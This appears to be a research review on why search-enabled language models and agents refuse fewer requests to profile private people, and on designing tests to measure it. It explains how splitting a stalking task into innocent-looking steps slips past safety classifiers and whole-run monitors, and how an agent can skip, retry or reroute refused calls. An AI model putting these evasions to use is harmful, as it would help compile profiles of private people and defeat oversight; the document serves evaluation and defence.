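A model that treats search results as fair to repeat should give out a phone number from an open web page but withhold the same number if it comes from a private file. The models that gave out a fictional reporter's contact details from a news page fit this prediction. But that experiment had no private version of the page, so the models might have given out the details from any source.

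Some evidence also goes against the idea. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports that GPT-5, working as a search agent, refused questions about who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely indexed fact about a public figure. The paper doesn't count these refusals, and questions about photographs may trigger a separate rule against recognising faces. Even so, public availability wasn't always enough to make the model answer. This explanation is the least tested of the six.

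### Steps that hide the purpose

If models comply because a request's purpose is hidden, dividing a task should reduce refusals, but turning on search shouldn't affect how they respond to an open request for a profile. The experiment by Chen and colleagues contradicted the second prediction, because models with search complied with open requests. Hidden purposes therefore can't explain the main result, although they may reduce refusals by agents that work in narrow steps.

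The action a user requests seems to affect whether a model calls a tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues replaced parts of harmful requests with neutral wording. Replacing the requested action raised the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for replacing the topic and 7 for removing a demand for detail. A narrow step, such as shortening a page, also replaces the harmful action with a neutral one.

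Safety classifiers, which are models that label text as harmful or harmless, have the same weakness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes 253 harmful tasks that its authors divided into an average of six steps each. Three classifiers saw each step alone and labelled about 97% of the steps harmless. If each of six steps has a 3% chance of raising a flag, and the flags are independent, the chance of catching a task at any point is

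1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 17%

The authors designed the steps to look harmless, so an ordinary user's steps might be easier to catch.

Suppose that someone wants to know where the choir singer spends her week, and makes five requests:

| Request | An ordinary reason for it | What the whole run shows so far |
|---|---|---|
| List the performers in a concert programme | A reporter wants to credit them | Interest in a concert |
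| Find out when the choir rehearses | A newcomer wants to join | Interest in one choir |
| Find out where one of the singers works | A former colleague wants to get in touch | One private person singled out |
| Shorten a public post about a school fair she helped to run | A parent missed the fair | Details from a third part of her life |
| Arrange some notes into a weekly timetable | Someone is planning their own week | Her likely movements, day by day |

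A screener that checks only the second request will find a question that choirs want people to ask. The last request could come from the singer herself. Only the full series of requests shows that the user has moved from asking about a group to collecting details of one woman's routine.

### What monitoring the whole run could add

A monitor that reads the full trajectory could count how many facts the model has collected about one private person and check the result before the user receives it. It would still have to choose when to step in. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a window for this, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it completes the harmful goal. In the choir example, flagging the first request would be too early, because it would stop anyone from reading a concert programme, and flagging the timetable after delivery would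 be too late to protect anyone. The third or fourth request would be a more sensible point.

The monitor still couldn't determine why the user wanted the timetable, and its reliability would depend on how openly the user worded the request. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues gave a classifier the user's request and the retrieved page. It caught 86.1% of the harmful pairs and flagged none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, the classifier caught only 35.0%. A company that monitored whole runs would also need to store or process the same personal details it was trying to protect.

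A user could defeat this kind of monitoring by splitting the requests across separate accounts, because each account's history would contain only a fragment, no more revealing than a single request. Using several companies' models would have the same effect, and the companies could join the fragments only by sharing their users' conversations. The user could also do the final step with an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company would see it. Whole-run monitoring would work best against people who make all their requests through one account.

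### The product around the model

If the product determines whether a model refuses, the same model should refuse at different rates in different products, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Changing the instructions should also change the model's refusal rate, even if its tools stay the same.

In *Mind the GAP*, the wording of the system prompt changed the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders reduced the share of chat refusals followed by an unsafe tool call from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B.

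The software around a model can also change its refusal rate without making it more harmful. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of directly worded harmful requests when used alone, but only 8.7% inside the scientific agent DrugAgent. The share of runs with a harmful result was 2.7% for the model alone and 1.3% for the agent. Some of the replies that were neither refusals nor harmful may have been useless or off topic.

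The search service could also withhold results. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with unanswerable questions. When the search tool returned a reason for withholding results instead of the results themselves, abstentions rose by 243% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, and invented answers fell by 84%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. A model would remember little about an obscure private person, so a service that blocked searches for such people could prevent most disclosures even if the model never refused.

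Product settings can't be the whole explanation, because refusals also fell in experiments where researchers wrote the surrounding software. In the step-by-step test by Rodríguez and colleagues, the agent-style instruction had little effect until the researchers added the tools.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning didn't bring back refusals in Chen and colleagues' profiling experiment, but it helped some models follow the privacy rule in Wen and Li's study, perhaps because only the models in that study had a rule to apply.

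If that is the reason, reasoning should also help when a model has learned a relevant refusal but fails to apply it when using tools. It should help much less when the model receives only a narrow step without its purpose. Reasoning could also produce a justification for complying, such as that the facts are already public.

The general studies don't settle the question. Rodríguez and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, pages opposing the harmful act had almost the same small effect on o4-mini, a reasoning model, as on GPT-4. Both models refused most of the requests anyway, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

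### Separating the explanations

Researchers have partly separated the effect of having a tool from the effect of reading a page for harmful requests in general, but not for profiles. When Chen and colleagues turned on search, the model gained a tool, pages about the person and the answers, and the interface probably changed too. Five things could each explain the drop in refusals they found: the model couldn't answer without search, its refusal training transfers poorly from conversation to tool use, it treats the task as summarising, it treats the information as already public, or the product's settings differ.

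A comparison that changed one thing at a time could separate these explanations. It would use one version of a model through one interface, with requests for profiles of invented people, whom the model couldn't know from training. The baseline would be an open request with no tools and no pages.

| Change | Explanation it would support if refusals fell |
|---|---|
| List a search tool, but supply no results | Refusals carry over poorly from conversation |
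| Paste in pages about the person that lack the requested facts | Retrieved text turns the request into summarising |
| Add the requested facts to those pages | Some refusals were inability |
| Present the same pages as public websites instead of private files | The model treats public facts as permissible |
| Divide the request into narrow steps | No single step shows the purpose |
| Repeat the request in the company's own app | The product decides |

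In every comparison, the researchers would need to count abstentions separately from refusals.

Outside researchers could run every comparison except the last with an ordinary API account. They could also run the last one, but they couldn't tell whether the app's system prompt, filters or search service had caused a difference, because only the company could change those one at a time.

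## How to test a search-enabled model for profiling

Why search weakens refusals is mainly a research question. Regulators and customers need to know how often a particular product gives a stranger a private person's profile on request, and how often it helps people with good reasons to look someone up. None of the studies described so far measured both.

### What existing benchmarks and guidance cover

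Most privacy benchmarks for agents test whether an agent protects records that its user or employer lets it read. Lahjouji and Colaco compare 13 of them, covering databases, document collections, software tools, memory and messages between agents. Two involve web agents, but none of the 13 measures whether an agent compiles a profile of a stranger from the open web.

Investigation using public sources, known professionally as open-source intelligence, is closer to profiling. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in that field, also found no shared open benchmark, and only one measurement of how often the tools invent facts.

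*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from several countries tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more detailed test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks, such as booking a flight or preparing for a new employee's first day. No task involved profiling, but several of the methods would suit a profiling test.

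| Test | People and data | Live web search? | Main gap for profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Real people who consented | Yes | No legitimate requests for comparison, and every declined run counts as a refusal |
| Wen and Li | Synthetic interviews about real people | Yes | The model starts from a text instead of a name |
| Ko and colleagues (InferLink) | Invented people in two tables | No | Ten-row tables take the place of the web |
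| Zhang and colleagues | Invented private records | No | Every task is harmless |
| Biéchy and colleagues | Invented users' accounts | No | The agent needs one fact about its own user |
| Baek and colleagues | Invented office and personal data | No | Every task is harmless |

Data protection regulators have also published documents on AI agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, a law firm's overview, lists four published between November 2025 and March 2026 by the EU's data protection supervisor and the national authorities of the UK, Spain and Turkey.

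The British regulator's report, ICO's *Tech Futures*, warns that people could lose privacy when agents search for information and combine it from several sources, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). It lists ways to evaluate agents among the opportunities for innovation but does not prescribe a test. The regulator states that the report is not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes. Spain has published 81 pages of guidance for companies that process personal data while designing or using agents, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. This guidance is therefore more relevant to a company's own handling of data than to what a member of the public can get from a chatbot.

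### The same people under different conditions

A profiling test should send the same requests about the same people through several set-ups. Three things need to vary:

| What varies | Versions | Problem in earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None, search, multi-step agent | Most tests of products had no run without search |
| Request | Open, with an ordinary purpose, divided into steps | Li's first study of divided steps had no plain request for comparison |
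| Software | Model through an API, shipped product | Chen and colleagues may have switched from one to the other when they turned on search |

The open request asks for everything public about a person and gives no reason. The second version adds an ordinary purpose, such as introducing a speaker, and the third asks for the same material in narrow steps. That makes 18 combinations, but some can't be tested because not every product lets users turn off search.

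When building their tables, Ko and colleagues rejected any scenario that an analyst could complete from one table. A profiling test needs a similar check, because if one staff page contains all the personal details the test asks for, the model only has to copy them.

The model must also be free to decline before it searches. Wen and Li required most of their search-enabled models to search at least once, which makes sense for measuring what a model can find but not how often it refuses. This requirement may have affected their results with the privacy rule. Under that rule, the three models that could skip searching retrieved the right name in 26% to 33% of runs, compared with 57% to 71% for six of the other eight. The models differ in other ways, so this only weakly suggests that the requirement had an effect.

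Web pages and search rankings change, so testers should run every version for one person on the same day, in random order, and save the pages. They can later replay the saved results to another model through an API, but not in a shipped product, which always searches the live web.

### Real and invented people

Testing on real people who consent exposes the model to what it would find on the web in practice, including old pages, errors and pages about others with the same name. Participants can also confirm inferences about their private lives that an outside annotator couldn't check. But people who agree to be profiled may be unusual, and the profiles will mention relatives who never agreed. Testers should delete the profiles after scoring, because they are the kind of file the testers are trying to prevent.

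Checking the facts takes more effort than collecting them. Chen and colleagues checked about 8,000 facts by hand for a single tool, and they say this is why they tested only 30 people. At one minute per fact, that checking would take about 133 hours. A test of 300 people would need more than 1,300 hours of checking, while the agent runs might cost a few hundred dollars.

When testers invent the people to be profiled, software can do most of the checking because the testers wrote every fact, and they also know which facts the model missed. Chen and colleagues say their agent's goal is to find as many of the available facts about a person as possible, but nobody had a complete list for a real person, so they could only count the facts it returned.

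Using invented people makes the test less realistic. Their pages usually have to be placed in a simulated web, which is tidier than the real one and which a released product can't search. A tester could publish the pages on live websites, but would have to wait for search engines to list them. Models may also detect that the setting is artificial, which could make them refuse more or less often than they would for a real user. Baek and colleagues report behaviour that suggested awareness of a simulation.

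A sensible compromise is to use several hundred invented people for the API tests and a few dozen volunteers for tests of the shipped product. The API tests should also include the volunteers. If a model refuses requests about both groups at similar rates in the API tests, the results for invented people become more credible.

Both groups should include people with different jobs and different amounts of information online, not only academics.

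### Requests that deserve an answer

Legitimate requests should make up about half of the test, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. Examples include a tenant's question about a landlord's court judgments, a request for a speaker's professional biography, and a volunteer's request to check what personal information about her is online. Some requests should concern public figures.

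Zhang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by calculating exposure twice, once for all tasks and once for completed tasks only:

exposure among completed tasks = completed tasks with unneeded personal data ÷ completed tasks

The agent with the lowest exposure, a small Llama model, retrieved unneeded data in 6.8% of all tasks but completed only 54% of them. Counting only completed tasks raised its exposure to 7.6%. Exposure rose for all ten agents, by at most 3.1 percentage points. This correction could be much larger in a profiling test, where refusals should be common, but it is imperfect because the tasks a model completes may be the easier ones.

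Reporting two figures side by side is simpler: the share of improper requests that produced a profile, and the share of legitimate requests that got a useful answer. A model that refuses everything scores zero on both. Combining the figures would hide the difference between a careful model and a useless one. In one security task that Baek and colleagues set, the models met at least 97% of the criteria for completing it correctly, but only 10% of runs met every criterion for handling data safely.

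People will disagree about which requests are legitimate, so testers should write down the expected response before giving the request to any model. Biéchy and colleagues had two reviewers inspect each task separately, and discarded or rewrote any task the reviewers disagreed on. For profiling, it would be better to keep some disputed requests and report them separately, because real users will send them.

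### Five outcomes

A simple count of refusals and answers combines outcomes that have very different meanings for privacy. A profiling test should separate at least five:

| Outcome | Definition | Example with the choir singer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines on grounds of policy or harm | It replies that it won't profile a private person |
| Inability | The model lacks a tool, or the run breaks down | It reaches its step limit before answering |
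| Abstention | The model could search, but found nothing or is unsure | It finds three singers with her name and can't tell them apart |
| Partial profile | The answer has correct facts but none from a list of highly sensitive ones | It names her choir and her employer |
| Full profile | The answer combines facts about her and includes highly sensitive ones | It adds her home address and where she is on Tuesday evenings |

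Testers must fix the list of sensitive facts in advance, or they could change what counts as partial or full after seeing the results. If a response includes a refusal but still describes the person in detail, the score should reflect what the user received, and the refusal can be noted separately.

Empty answers are the hardest to classify. Ko and colleagues counted a refusal only when the agent explicitly declined on safety grounds, not when it tried to find a match and failed. Wen and Li's "no candidate" category includes both refusals and failed attempts. The tester can often tell them apart by reading the trajectory. If the retrieved pages contained the facts, the model withheld them. If the model searched properly and the pages lacked the facts, it probably abstained. When a model returns nothing without searching, the tester can send a harmless request about the same person to check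 that the search tool works.

The results should also include inability. Baek and colleagues excluded runs that reached the step limit, which removed 17 of 180 runs on one set of tasks. Biéchy and colleagues calculated their results only from runs that finished the task, so their main figures would omit an agent that opened a confidential account but failed to finish. In a profiling test, an agent that finds someone's address and then crashes should be scored as inability for its answer and exposure for its trajectory.

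Baek and colleagues have a useful way to show when a failure makes a model look safe. If an agent never sent an email, for example, they marked the criterion about whether the email leaked anything "not applicable", and they reported how often this happened. For one model, 19.1% of the safety criteria on a set of tasks were not applicable in South Korea's version of the test, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. A safety score alone would not have shown that the model often failed before reaching the risky step.

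### Scoring the facts and the steps

Each fact in a profile needs two ratings, one for accuracy and one for sensitivity. It is better to report how many profiles contained at least one correct, highly sensitive fact, and which kinds, than to add up the sensitivity ratings. A sum can make many mildly sensitive facts look worse than a few highly sensitive ones. On the seven-point scale that Chen and colleagues used, 40 academic accomplishments at 3.1 each total 124, while a home location (6.9) and a close relationship (6.5) total 13.4. The accomplishments would look about nine times as harmful as the two facts a stalker wants.

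A tester can also measure what a profile helps someone do. Chen and colleagues used their 30 volunteers' profiles to write job suggestions, product suggestions and headlines for each person, and mixed these with versions based on ordinary search. The volunteers, who didn't know which were which, preferred the versions from the full profile 83% to 93% of the time. This test measures persuasion, not stalking or fraud, but it shows whether the extra facts matter.

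The scoring questions should have factual yes-or-no answers. Baek and colleagues wrote 5 to 15 specific criteria for each task. For example, they asked whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for software), rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". A profiling test could ask whether the answer names the street the person lives on or says where the person is at a particular time. Software or a language model can then do most of the scoring, with people checking a sample.

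Testers should apply the same questions to the model's queries, retrieved pages and notes as to its answer. They should score this trajectory separately from the answer, because a combined score would treat finding an address the same as disclosing it.

The tester should count wrong-person identifications separately. Wen and Li looked at runs in which the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer. In 81.6% of these runs, it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. The tester should record how many real people outside the test the model named and whether it gave their contact details. Some of the invented people should share a name, since shared names make such mistakes likely.

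### How many runs a test needs

Thirty people are enough to detect a collapse in refusals but too few to show that a product is safe. The Wilson interval is a standard range for the true rate behind an observed share p in n runs:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model refuses 21 of 30 requests, the 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) for its refusal rate runs from about 52% to 83%. If it refuses none of 30, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 11%. Likewise, a product that compiles no profiles in 30 runs could still compile them for up to about one in nine people.

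To show with 95% confidence that profiling succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs enough runs that a true rate of 1% would very probably have produced a success:

(1 − 0.01)^n < 0.05, so n ≥ 299

All 299 runs must end without a profile. A tester who wants to allow for one profile has to plan for 473 runs from the start. Even a 1% rate may be too high for a popular product, since 100,000 profiling requests a month would produce 1,000 profiles.

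The runs also have to be independent, and ten runs about the same person are not. If each person gets m runs, and results for the same person have correlation ρ, the effective number of runs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester runs the model ten times on each of 30 people, and the correlation between runs on the same person is 0.3. The 300 runs then provide about as much information as 81 independent runs, and a test with no successes would rule out only success rates above about 3.6%. Repeated runs still show how much a model's response varies, but testing more people adds more information.

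Comparing two set-ups takes fewer runs than proving that a rate is close to zero. Testers would need about 93 people in each set-up for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 70% to 50%. Using the same people in both usually lowers that number. With 18 combinations, a few differences will probably look significant by chance, so testers should name their main comparison in advance.

### Why refusals per call mislead

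An agent may call its model hundreds of times for one profile. Suppose that it makes 500 calls and that the model refuses each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that a run meets at least one refusal is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

A developer could truthfully report that the model refused at some point in nearly every run. Whether anyone was protected depends on how the agent responds to a refusal:

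| Agent's response to a refusal | Result |
|---|---|
| Stops the run | About 0.7% of runs finish |
| Skips that call and continues | Every run finishes, with about 5 of the 500 calls missing |
| Repeats the call once, and stops if the model refuses again | About 95% of runs finish |

In the last case, the chance that the model refuses the same call twice is 1 in 10,000, so the chance of this happening at least once in 500 calls is only about 5%. This assumes that refusals are independent, which they probably aren't. A model may refuse one step every time, such as combining the facts into a weekly routine, and then repeating the call won't help. But the person running the agent could send that step to another model.

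The main result should be the share of runs that end with a profile. The test agent should skip or repeat refused calls, as a determined user's agent would. The refusal rate per call is still useful to a developer who wants to know which steps the model classifies as harmful.

### Who should run the test, and how often

Developers are best placed to run the full design because only they can change each part of a product separately. But they also have a stake in a good result, so an outside body should repeat part of the test on the shipped product, using profiling targets and requests the developer hasn't seen. Government institutes are a natural choice because they can negotiate access, while an independent researcher might break a company's terms by testing without permission.

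Two teams may get different results even when they try to run the same test. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on the tasks, models and scoring criteria, but each built its own software. On Singapore's six tasks, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version and 35.0% in South Korea's. In the other five comparisons, the two versions' scores differed by less than five percentage points. Each figure rests on only six tasks, so the large gap may be partly chance. Even so, a company shouldn't treat a small improvement over a rival's published score as meaningful unless the same team tested both products.

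Publishing the full test would help others check it, but would also give attackers a working method and let developers train models on the answers. Wen and Li are keeping their interviews and the correct names private, and are designing a hosted service where researchers can run tests under controlled access. Lermen and colleagues described their agent only in outline. Testers could publish the scoring rules, types of request and totals for a profiling test, and keep the people's identities and the exact wording of the requests private.

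Wen and Li also argue that developers should test for re-identification before releasing a model. Developers should test for profiling at the same time, and repeat both tests after any major change to the model, system prompt or search service, since each can change what the model refuses.

Between full tests, a monthly check of 30 new people would catch large failures. If the share of runs that produced a profile rose to 10%, the check would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one profile. If the share rose to only 1%, the chance would be about 26%, so a monthly check that found no profiles couldn't replace the full test.

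### What changes with open-weight models

When someone downloads a model's weights, they don't get the protections that the company adds to its own service, such as filters and blocked searches. Wen and Li warn against assuming that such safeguards will persist when others run the model themselves.

The developer of an open-weight model should therefore test it without those protections, inside a capable agent. The developer should also train a copy further to stop refusing and test that copy, because anyone who downloads the weights can attempt the same training. This second test measures what the model can do for a determined user. The developer has to run it before release because it can't recall copies afterwards.

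The results can also become outdated even if the weights stay the same, because someone may build a better agent around the model. Outside testers can help by keeping the exact model and rerunning it with new software for years.

Commercial products are worth testing even though open-weight models are available, because running a large model privately takes equipment and skill, and many people who would misuse a free app won't go to that trouble. But refusals can't be the main protection against those who do. An agent built on downloaded weights usually still needs a search service to find an obscure person, so testers should examine search services too. They could run the same agent with and without results from data brokers and count how many sensitive facts it fails to find without them.
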